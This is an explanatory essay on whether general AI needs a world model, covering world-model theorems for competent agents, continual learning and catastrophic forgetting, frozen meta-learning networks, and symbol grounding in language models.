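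They measure competence by a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would repair the machine or find the engineer 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally or how it was trained, except that in the original theorem it must not choose its actions at random.

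The proof uses either-or goals as bets. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability P each time a robot pushes it. An experimenter who does not know P tells the robot to either press a green button now and then have the door open on at most k of the next 25 pushes, or press a red button now and then have it open on more than k. The robot can take as long as it likes to get back into position between pushes. It cannot influence how often the door opens, so its only important decision is which button to press.

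The experimenter now asks for the robot's choice at every value of k from 0 to 25. A competent robot presses red when k is low and green when k is high. The point at which it switches must lie near the typical number of successful pushes, so dividing that point by 25 gives an estimate of P. The experimenter needs to see only the robot's first action on each goal and doesn't have to watch it push the door.

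Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. At k = 11, green would succeed with probability 0.35 and red with probability 0.65. The robot has to reach nine-tenths of the best possible success rate, and green would give it little more than half, so it must press red. At k = 13 the probabilities are reversed, so it must press green. At k = 12 they are equal, so it can press either button. The switch therefore comes at 12 or 13, and the experimenter estimates P as 0.48 or 0.52.

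For the general case, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is never more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The formula comes from the statistics of repeated trials. In N pushes, the number of successes has mean NP and variance NP(1 − P). The competence condition implies that this number has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of falling at or above the switching point, and at least the same probability of falling at or below it. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, so the switching point must be within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of NP. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and pushing and one for the result, and the button press adds one more, so n = 2N + 1. Dividing that distance by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound.

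With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at n = 51 (25 pushes) and about 0.033 at n = 501 (250 pushes). The bound of 0.105 is much larger than the actual error in the door example, which was at most 0.02, because the formula has to cover every value of P and δ.

The same formula shows that even a poor agent must have a good model if it can pursue long goals. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs to achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but at n = 451 the bound on its error is again 0.105. The formula does not guarantee a good model of rare events. If the door opens once in a hundred pushes, the bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 51 is 0.021, about twice the probability that the door opens, so the agent could meet this standard of competence while treating the door as permanently shut.

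### How much the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without a model of the world. How far this supports premise 2 depends on whether a general agent would have to meet their standard of competence.

An agent that bets well on how often a door will open already knows, in effect, how often it will open. The theorem is therefore less surprising than the paper's title. It is valuable because it holds for every kind of agent, including one whose designers tried to avoid giving it a model. Richens and colleagues also expect other sets of tasks to yield the same result, but leave identifying them to future work.

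The proof recovers the probability of one transition at a time. Recovering the door's probability requires an agent that is competent at bets about the door, but this competence doesn't show what the agent knows about the stove. Competence at some of the goals in a world therefore proves only that the agent has parts of a world model. Proving that the model is complete requires showing that the agent is competent at bets about everything in its world.

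A person would fail the test at great depth, because nobody comes within 10% of the best possible success rate on every goal with 501 sub-goals. Yet someone who can cook, drive and learn a new card game is general by the usual definitions of AGI, which are based on the breadth of human abilities. The theorem shows that an agent that is very reliable over long sequences must have accurate predictive information. Human-level generality may require predicting fewer things, with much less accuracy.

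Some kinds of competence also don't require a model. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider agents whose goals must always come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. All actions are then equally good for any immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are, so any pattern of choices by a perfect agent is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1. More generally, an agent that cares only about the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is.

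This is partly compatible with Brooks's view. A robot whose only task is to avoid the next obstacle can do it perfectly without a world model. The need for a model grows gradually as goals get longer. At n = 5, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.37, which rules out very little.

### An experiment with trained agents

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that do not meet their standard. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. The agents learned from records of random behaviour in this world that were 500 to 10,000 steps long. For each record length, the researchers trained ten agents, then used a simplified version of the betting method to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

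Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them, but the method still worked. With a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The error also shrank as agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem. Raising the depth setting further eventually made little difference, presumably because most of the remaining error was the agents' own error about the world. For the agents with the most training, the average error was 0.032 at a setting of 100 and 0.031 at 600.

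The experiment shows that someone can recover a model from an unreliable agent's choices alone when the agent has one, at least in a very small world. It does not show that agents trained without a model acquire one. According to the paper's appendix, each agent learned an explicit model from its records and used it to work out the best policy.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem applies only to agents that choose their actions deterministically and see the complete state of the world. Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and hardly any see the complete state.

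Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below one half. The method requires this limit because an agent that chose its button by coin toss would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would contain no information. Below the limit, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference in odds is large, so the experimenter can still find the switching point, but less exactly. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's formula limits the error to about 0.19 with 25 pushes and 0.046 with 250, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for an agent that never randomises.

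Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original bet on 25 pushes covers every possible order of successes and failures, more than 33 million sequences. Cifuentes replaces it with a choice between a run of successes of one length and a run of failures of another. An agent that does not randomise still reveals the probability through its choices, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer. Using simpler goals makes what the theorem requires of an agent more realistic.

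The extension to partly hidden worlds is weaker evidence about real agents. Cifuentes proves that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, and admits that this is counterintuitive. It holds because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can place its bet and then move about at random until it happens to have made enough attempts, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

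In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has the agent bet on its own future observations, an approach that suits hidden states better. For instance, a robot in a corridor of identical doors might have to bet on whether it will see its charger if it walks forward ten steps. Nayebi requires the agent to do well only *on average* over a set of such tests, which is more realistic because real systems tend to be good at some tasks and hopeless at others.

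A small calculation shows why good average performance requires predictive information. Suppose the robot will see the charger with probability 0.8. Betting "yes" succeeds 80% of the time and betting "no" 20%, so a robot that bets "no" a fraction *w* of the time succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6*w*. Relative to the best possible rate of 0.8, its shortfall is 0.75*w*. To keep the shortfall within 5%, the robot can bet "no" at most about 7% of the time. Something in the robot must therefore distinguish this situation from one in which the charger is probably behind it. Nayebi uses the same reasoning to derive a theorem about what such agents must remember.

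The argument works only if the tests are informative. When nearly every test has the same correct answer, an agent can do well by always giving that answer, much as the regulator with the shutter kept the room at 20 degrees without information about the weather. Nayebi therefore assumes a reasonable supply of both tests with a clear "yes" answer and tests with a clear "no" answer. Nayebi concludes more generally that different tasks require different internal structure, and that no theorem can show that an agent must track a difference its goals never test.

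Correct yes-or-no bets also don't determine the probabilities, because an agent should bet "yes" whether the chance of seeing the charger is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the number, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Repeating this with different lotteries shows where the agent changes its preference. With ten lotteries per test and an average shortfall of 1%, Nayebi's formula gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.15.

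Even a perfect set of transition probabilities would leave some questions about cause and effect open. The probabilities describe what would happen if the agent took each of its available actions, but they don't in general determine whether a particular patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Nor do they always identify causes among things that happen together. Suppose again that an impact produces a beep and a flash at the same moment. An agent that can't mute the beep can predict both perfectly and achieve all its goals without knowing whether one causes the other. Researchers who think, as Thórisson does, that general intelligence requires causal understanding therefore can't rely on these theorems alone.

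### Containing a model and using one

If "model" means predictive information, these theorems make a good case that premise 2 holds for agents that are competent enough over long enough sequences. The policy must contain this information, since someone who knows only how the agent would choose can extract it. This is much more than Conant and Ashby proved.

The agent need not use this information to plan. It could instead look up its actions in an enormous printed table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. Such an agent would pass every test in the theorem, and an experimenter could recover the door's probability from its choices, but it would never predict anything or compare two courses of action. Richens and colleagues accept this. They say their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning, and that they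 make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

The difference matters when the world changes. Suppose somebody oils the sticky door. An agent that keeps a separate estimate of how often the door opens can correct that one number and replan all its tasks. The agent with the table would have to replace every entry that depends on the door, and nothing in the table marks which entries those are. Thórisson and Talbot's small two-way models are meant for this kind of correction. The theorems give no reason to think a general agent must have anything like these models, because a policy can contain predictive information without a separate part for each fact.

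Whether an agent uses a model depends on its internal workings, which its choices in an unchanged world may not reveal. Researchers can look for a representation of some fact inside a network, alter it, and see whether the agent then acts as if the fact had changed. They have also applied this method to language models. Brooks could therefore accept the theorem of Richens and colleagues and still deny that intelligent agents work by using an internal model of the world.

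The theorems also don't show where the information came from, because the proofs start from a finished policy and establish only what it contains. An agent could have learned the door's probability by pushing the door, read it in a manual, or received it from a programmer, and it would make the same bets. The theorems therefore don't support Premise 4, that the material must come from sensory experience.

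Finally, the theorems don't require the model to keep growing. Richens and colleagues assume a finite world whose transition probabilities never change, so an agent could finish its model and stop learning. Both a frozen policy and one that is still learning can meet their standard of competence.

In one respect their standard counts against learners, because the agent must choose well on its first action, before it has gained any experience in the test. A robot that enters an unfamiliar building and learns its way around within an hour does not meet the standard when it arrives, though it may an hour later, whereas a robot with a complete plan of the building in memory could meet it at once. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, would be more impressed by the robot that had to learn. The theorem therefore concerns generality across many goals in one familiar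 world, while the argument for cumulative modelling is mostly about unfamiliar worlds.

An earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) comes closer to that case. They proved that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging environment. But the agent could also have a complete causal model covering all those changes before it meets any of them.

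Richens and colleagues do expect learning during use to matter in practice. They write that when nobody can feasibly model a domain beforehand, an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks and will need to do some learning on the spot. Conant and Ashby similarly remarked that a regulator needs a changing model if the system it regulates changes. Both points depend on how much of the world an agent could learn in advance and how quickly that knowledge would go out of date.

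## Whether the model must keep growing after training

Premise 3 is that no model of the world can be complete beforehand, so a general agent's model must keep growing. Growth can mean keeping up with particular facts, such as which road is closed today, or forming new concepts, as someone does when first studying chemistry. A system might keep up with facts just by taking notes. Most of the dispute is about whether a system can form new concepts without changing its weights.

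### A world bigger than the agent

Sutton's big world hypothesis is the most general argument for premise 3. In a 2024 paper, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent much smaller than its environment can't observe all of it or store the best action for every situation. It has to rely on approximations, and one that works well in one place may work badly in another. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they conclude that agents must update their approximations continuously.

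Suppose a robot pushes on a door that opens on 90% of pushes in summer and 10% in winter. The robot has no memory to spare for tracking the season. If it always makes the same prediction, it will be right about half the time. If it predicts whatever happened on the last push, it will be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and going by the majority of recent pushes brings it closer to 90%. A robot with more memory could store the season, but a real environment has far more hidden influences than any agent could store.

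However, the robot's rule stays the same, and only the remembered outcome changes. The example therefore supports continual updating but does not show that the agent's policy, or the weights that encode it, must change.

More computing power may not remove the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports one of Javed and Sutton's reasons, that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which an agent is limited however large its capacity, because it is part of the environment.

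*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different neural networks are converging on the same representation of reality. If that is right, an agent that trained in enough varied simulations could act in the real world without learning anything more.

Both hypotheses could be partly true. A network might learn the laws of mechanics and the usual layout of kitchens once and for all, but still not know where a particular household keeps its knives. The size of the world is a strong reason to think an agent must keep taking in information, but a weaker reason to think it must keep forming new concepts.

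### What an agent must remember

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a more exact result. Their agent may be in any of several "domains", versions of an environment that can look the same but respond differently to its actions. The agent is not told which domain it is in, so it must infer this from what happens.

Imagine a robot that pilots two identical-looking boats, one of which has its wheel wired in reverse. The robot has to take the left branch where a river forks. On the normal boat it should turn the wheel left, and on the other boat right. Suppose that:

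- the robot always reaches the fork (a reach probability of 1);
- the correct turn is worth 1 more than the wrong one (the value gap);
- the fork comes one step into the journey, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 (the discount);
- on either boat, the robot's expected score is at most 0.1 below the best possible (the shortfall).

A wrong turn loses the robot 0.9, measured from the start of the journey. To keep its expected loss within 0.1, the probability of a wrong turn can be at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The robot must therefore turn the wheel left at least 88.9% of the time on the normal boat and at most 11.1% of the time on the reversed one. The river looks the same and the goal is the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from the robot's memory. The probability distributions over its memory contents at the fork, one for each boat, must be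 at least 0.889 − 0.111 ≈ 0.78 apart.

This distance, known as total variation, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. At 0.78, someone who could read the robot's memory could guess which boat it was on with about 89% accuracy. In general,

distance ≥ 1 − ε/(ρ·γ^t·g) − ε/(ρ·γ^t′·g)

where ε is the shortfall, ρ the reach probability, γ the discount per step, g the value gap, and t and t′ the number of steps the agent takes to reach the fork in each domain. The result holds for any form of memory. It doesn't guarantee that the agent can get the information it needs. If nothing before the fork reveals how the wheel is wired, no robot can do this well on both boats.

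Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated maze, where a corridor led to a fork and the "up" and "down" controls were reversed in one of the two domains. An agent without memory reached its goal in 19% of trials. Guessing would have given 50%, but training had pulled this agent in opposite directions at the fork, and it often hovered there until time ran out. Agents with memory, which also had to discover the domain, succeeded in 75% to 88% of trials. When they first reached the fork, their memories contained no information about the domain. After they had entered one arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the domain from their memories with at least 97% accuracy.

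A second theorem connects this memory to world models. If the memory holds enough information to predict how well the agent could do on a suitable set of test goals, it also holds enough to approximately reconstruct how the world will respond to the agent's next action.

The theorems don't establish premise 3 because the memory they require has to last only for one episode. Yamin and colleagues define this memory as a function of what has happened since the episode began, so the robot could wipe its memory after each voyage and still meet their standard. A network with frozen weights could also meet it if it had some working memory. If the episode were a 40-year career, the agent might have to retain information for decades, but only enough to identify which of the possible domains it was in, as far as this affected its choices. The theorems don't require the agent to form any concept that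 it lacked at the start.

### Where new knowledge can go

A language model can hold new information in its weights, its context or an external memory. Changes to the weights outlast the context and can alter how the model interprets everything it reads afterwards. Notes in an external memory can last as long, but they help only if the model can interpret them.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a model that relies on stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out an advantage of notes over weights: people can delete a harmful document from a database, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights.

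Models don't learn during use partly because of a technical limit, but developers also choose to keep the weights frozen. Transformer notes that if a model updated itself after every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

### Why updating the weights is hard

The technical limit begins with catastrophic forgetting, which a network with only two weights is enough to show. Suppose its output is

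w₁ × (first input) + w₂ × (second input)

and both weights start at 0. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. Training raises the weights equally until each is 0.5. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the correct output is 0. The network gives 0.5, and since only w₁ contributed to this error, training lowers w₁ to 0. Task B is now solved, but the network's answer to task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

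Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks. Training on B alone doesn't find them, because nothing in task B shows that w₂ should rise to make up for the loss. If the developers alternate between the tasks, the weights gradually approach 0 and 1. According to Transformer, one workaround AI companies use is to mix old examples with new ones. This requires keeping the old data and training on it again, which becomes expensive when that data is a large part of the internet.

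Networks can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated it by training networks on thousands of tasks in succession, using the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The final version of this work, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues, 2024), found the same problem across many kinds of network and learning algorithm, and in reinforcement learning.

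Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but keeps resetting a small fraction of its least-used units to random values. A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond in varied ways that training can build on. Continued training can reduce that variety, and the resets restore it. Dohare and colleagues found that only algorithms that kept adding diversity in this way maintained plasticity indefinitely. Resetting units counters the loss of plasticity, but it doesn't by itself protect old knowledge. Sutton, who took part in the research, nevertheless believes that the ideas behind the algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital.

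### Recent attempts

A popular compromise for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones added to the model. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and says that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

Google Research has tried changing the design of the network. In Titans, first published in December 2024, a small memory module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, arranges a network in layers, some with weights that respond to new information immediately and others with weights that hold steady to prevent forgetting.

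HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard designs on several benchmarks. But it has at most 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and Google tested how well it retained information, not whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning (learning new things in sequence without losing old ones), told Transformer that such models probably just forget a little less. They also still need people to supply neatly packaged data. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that his own work was enough.

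*Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, combines updates to a language model's weights with learning in context. According to the paper, changing the weights risks making the model forget what it has learned and become less able to learn new things. Learning in context is fast and takes little compute, but usually can't match the gains from changing the weights. If so, a system that can do both should do better than one limited to either. Even if changing the weights is useful in this way, general intelligence may not require it.

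### Frozen networks that learn

Memory-based meta-learning is the most direct challenge to the idea that the weights must keep changing. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how training can produce a network that keeps learning after its weights are fixed.

Suppose a developer trains a network to predict coin tosses. Each training episode uses a new coin, whose probability of landing heads can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The network can't memorise the answer, because the next episode will have a different coin. To predict well, it has to adjust its forecast as the tosses come in, and the best way to do this is by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the best estimate that the next toss will be heads is

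(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After seven heads in eight tosses, for example, the network should give heads a probability of 0.8. Once training has taught it to do this, the developer can freeze the weights. The network will still learn about each new coin, using a memory that needs to hold only the two counts.

Ortega and colleagues show that networks trained in this way come close to the best possible strategy. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) also examined the computations inside trained agents. On a range of prediction and gambling tasks, the agents behaved like ideal Bayesian learners, and their computations were similar enough that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

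This works only for the kinds of tasks that the training covers. If half of the training coins had landed heads 40% of the time and the other half 60%, an ideal network would never give heads a probability above 0.6, even after a thousand heads in a row, because it would have learned only to distinguish between those two kinds of coin.

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to widen the class as far as possible in their 2024 paper *Learning Universal Predictors*. They trained networks on the output of randomly generated computer programs. They were aiming at an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which considers every pattern that a computer could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. An ideal predictor could discover any computable regularity without changing its learning rule, so premise 3 can't be true of all possible minds. But no real computer can run such a predictor,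 and a finite network can only approximate it. How far a frozen network can go beyond what its training prepared it for is therefore a practical question.

### Inborn knowledge

Animal behaviour is another reason to think that learning during life matters less than it seems. In a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, shaped by evolution over many generations, rather than from clever learning. Spiders hunt from birth, for example, and a colt can walk within hours. On this view, training a language model corresponds partly to evolution, so it would be a mistake to expect a finished model to learn as much as a child does.

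The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, though. It contains about three billion letters, or at most six billion bits of information. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Listing these connections would take about 37 bits for each one, for a total of around 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome can therefore only supply rules for building a brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He thinks the inborn structure these rules produce also helps animals learn quickly.

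The animals that depend most on inborn skills also tend to be specialists. A spider's ability to hunt supports the claim that an agent can be competent without learning, which nobody in this debate denies. It doesn't show that inborn skills could enable an agent to handle chemistry, or anything else its ancestors never met. A language model is better placed than a spider, because its training covers much of what people have written, including chemistry.

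### H.M.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a language model's loss of its context to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. The best-known person with this condition was Henry Molaison (H.M.). In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon tried to relieve his severe epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, which is crucial for forming new memories. His seizures became less frequent, but he could no longer remember new facts or events for more than a short time.

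His intelligence seemed unaffected. His surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, slightly above his score before the operation. He could hold a conversation and reason about what was in front of him. If general intelligence required a model that kept growing, one would expect him to have lost that intelligence.

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that H.M. had already built his model, over 27 years of ordinary life. An IQ test takes an hour or two and doesn't require anyone to remember its contents the following week. But H.M. could not master a new profession. He worked at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and afterwards couldn't describe the place or what he did there.

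He also hadn't stopped learning altogether. Over several days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. Eventually he could also draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation. His case is therefore poor evidence about what a mind that had completely stopped learning could do.

H.M.'s case does show that someone can still use a wide range of abilities after an operation that badly impairs their capacity to acquire new ones. An AGI, as usually defined, has to do both, so a language model that could learn nothing new would not meet the definition. But a language model's training is much broader than the 27 years of life H.M. had before his operation. Someone who had trained for a thousand professions before losing the ability to form new memories would rarely need to learn another.

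### Whether notes and a long context are enough

By 2025, the debate had moved from whether AI systems need to learn during use to whether they can do so without new weights. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, argues from experience in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that they can't. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools with language models to edit transcripts and pick out clips, and he rates the models' work at five out of ten. He says the main problem is that they don't improve with practice as his human editors do.

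Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions about what went wrong. No student would learn to play from reading the instructions, however good they became. He grants that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its suggestions become useful after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but it loses what it learned about his style when the session ends.

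Automatic summaries don't solve the problem either. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

The saxophone example is persuasive because playing is a physical skill that nobody can put fully into words. Editing is partly like that too, but notes can include examples of good and bad edits as well as instructions, and later models may be better at choosing what to write down. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It suggests training models to do this with reinforcement learning, but describes the scheme as an untested sketch.

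Some of Patel's critics address economic impact rather than generality. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that language models would transform the economy even if they stayed at roughly their current level and never gained the ability to learn continually. A system could well do that without being general. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees with Patel more directly. *Transformer* quotes his prediction that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

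Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a similar position. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he acknowledged that models need trillions of words of training, far more than any person reads, but said they learn and adapt very well within a context of a million tokens once trained. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he places this kind of learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and thinks the remaining difference from human learners probably doesn't matter.

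A million tokens is about a dozen novels' worth of text, which is ample for a week's correspondence and perhaps for the useful part of six months in a job. But capacity is only part of the issue, since a person who owns a dozen chemistry textbooks may still not understand chemistry.

### Byrnes's argument about new concepts

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) bases his argument on this difference between having information and understanding it. He imagines training a language model on data with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context and asking it to solve difficult problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however many notes it wrote for itself.

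His reason is that a typical language model has a limited number of layers in which to work out new concepts. To produce each token, it passes information up through the layers once, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. Understanding one concept can require understanding others first, as eigenvectors require matrix multiplication, which requires matrices. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has 100 layers and needs 20 to work out each new concept from the ones before it. A chain of six new concepts would require 120 layers, so the model would run out before it reached the last. A student avoids this problem by learning each concept before moving on to the next, so she doesn't have to work it out again. Byrnes thinks this learning requires a change in the brain's equivalent of weights.

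One commenter replied that the model can go beyond a single pass by writing down what it has worked out and reading it back. A good sentence about matrices, the commenter suggested, might let the lowest layers process what had previously required all the layers. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good sentences about matrices, and that the model's own notes are just more text of the same kind. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers.

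The disagreement comes down to how far a written explanation can shorten the work of understanding. The argument about layers shows that there is some limit for a network of fixed depth, but not where that limit lies or that useful new ideas usually lie beyond it. Byrnes himself said that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment.

Byrnes is also sceptical of claims that a frozen network can pick up a learning process by imitation. Some developers train a network on records of another agent improving at a game, in the hope that it will copy the improvement and not just the final skill. As a test, Byrnes proposes cutting off the records before the agent has finished improving and seeing whether the network goes on to overtake it. A commenter offered a published graph as evidence that a network had done this, but later conceded that he had misread it. Byrnes accepts that learning in context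 can imitate a small number of weight updates, but doubts that it can imitate millions of them, each building on the last.

Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. It uses a second network to produce LoRA weights without a lengthy training run. Byrnes replied that this wasn't continual learning in his sense, which requires an open-ended capacity to build new ways of thinking on top of earlier ones. By that standard, changing the weights is necessary but far from sufficient.

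He does grant that a frozen model can do a lot without learning anything. He suggests that someone who had read code around the clock for a hundred years would only need to recombine what they already knew to complete programming tasks that take other people eight hours. His opponent in the debate about layers similarly suggests that AI research may need few concepts the models don't already have. If most human work is like this, a frozen model could do much of it, and premise 3 would matter mainly for discoveries and for jobs that depend on knowledge nobody has written down.

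Byrnes proposes a more demanding test, in which a data centre full of AI systems is sealed for the equivalent of a hundred years. Human geniuses would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but he doubts that language models would, even if they could retrain on their own output. Some of his readers expect such retraining to work. If it did, the systems' weights would be changing in response to their discoveries, so their success would be evidence for premise 3.

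## Whether the model must be built from sensory input

Premise 4 is that a general agent's model grows out of sensory experience. Reading text counts as experience on Thórisson's broad definition, so the version worth testing is the narrower one. It often runs three requirements together:

- The learner needs *sensory data*, such as video or sound.
- It needs a *body* that it can move around in the world.
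- It needs to see the consequences of *actions*.

A system can meet one of these requirements without the others. A security camera collects sensory data but has no limbs and doesn't act. A program can act and observe the results by editing code, running it and reading the error messages, but it has no body and no senses in the ordinary meaning of the word.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

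The philosophical case for premise 4 goes back to 1990, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the "symbol grounding problem". Grounding is the connection between a system's internal symbols and the things in the world they stand for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells Harnad's example of a system that has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every word it looks up leads only to more Chinese words. It could learn which words define which, but never that one of them stands for horses.

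Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own, instead of a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". According to *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), he answered that the system also needs nonsymbolic representations. Some would resemble sensory input, and others would capture the features that all members of a category share.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, points out that looking up words stops being circular once the reader knows enough of the words in the definitions. For example, someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a dictionary. The paper holds that the starting words almost certainly get their meaning from the ability to pick out the things they refer to through the senses and movement. Harnad's argument therefore supports a need for sensory data, and perhaps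 for a body, but only for a starting vocabulary.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to language models. Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models instead learn from how people use words, and most people who wrote about horses had seen one. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these models exploit human grounding without having any themselves. On that account, they succeed where the training text is plentiful, accurate and consistent, so we should expect them to do worst on things people rarely write down, such as how wide to open the fingers to pick up a cup.

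Adding sensors might not satisfy a determined critic. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Searle, whose "Chinese room" argument preceded Harnad's, thought cameras and microphones would give a symbol-manipulating system "just more Chinese". But Searle was asking whether a machine understands anything. Premise 4 is about competence, so it is more useful to ask what a system that has only read about the world gets wrong.

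### What text conveys about the senses

Relations between things can reveal a lot about the things themselves. Suppose a reader knows no geography but has a list of the straight-line distances between every pair of a hundred nearby cities. The reader could draw a map of the cities from the list, but couldn't tell which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. A few sentences about which cities lie north or east of others would settle both.

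Colour has a similar structure, with orange between red and yellow. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues as showing that language models recover parts of this structure from text alone.

Language conveys other sensory knowledge less well. Xu and colleagues compared language models with people on ratings of words, such as how pleasant a thing is or how strongly people experience it through touch. In their preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), they concluded that language alone can convey emotion, salience and how easily people can picture something, but that it gives an "impoverished" knowledge of sensation and movement. In the version they published in 2025, the models again agreed closely with people on non-sensory ratings and less closely on sensory and motor ones.

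These results suggest that sensory data adds something. But Xu and colleagues found signs that human-likeness may not rise steadily with more sensory input, and they suggest that partial access to the senses could be enough.

*The Grounding Gap* extends the comparison to abstract concepts. When people list the properties of an abstract idea, they often mention bodily sensations, emotions and social situations. The study repeated two such experiments on 21 language models and found that their answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. But it also found features related to the same sensory and social dimensions inside Google's Gemma models, so a model may contain information that does not show up in its answers. The method of testing matters too, because a 2024 study by Trott found that language models can approximate people's sensorimotor ratings.

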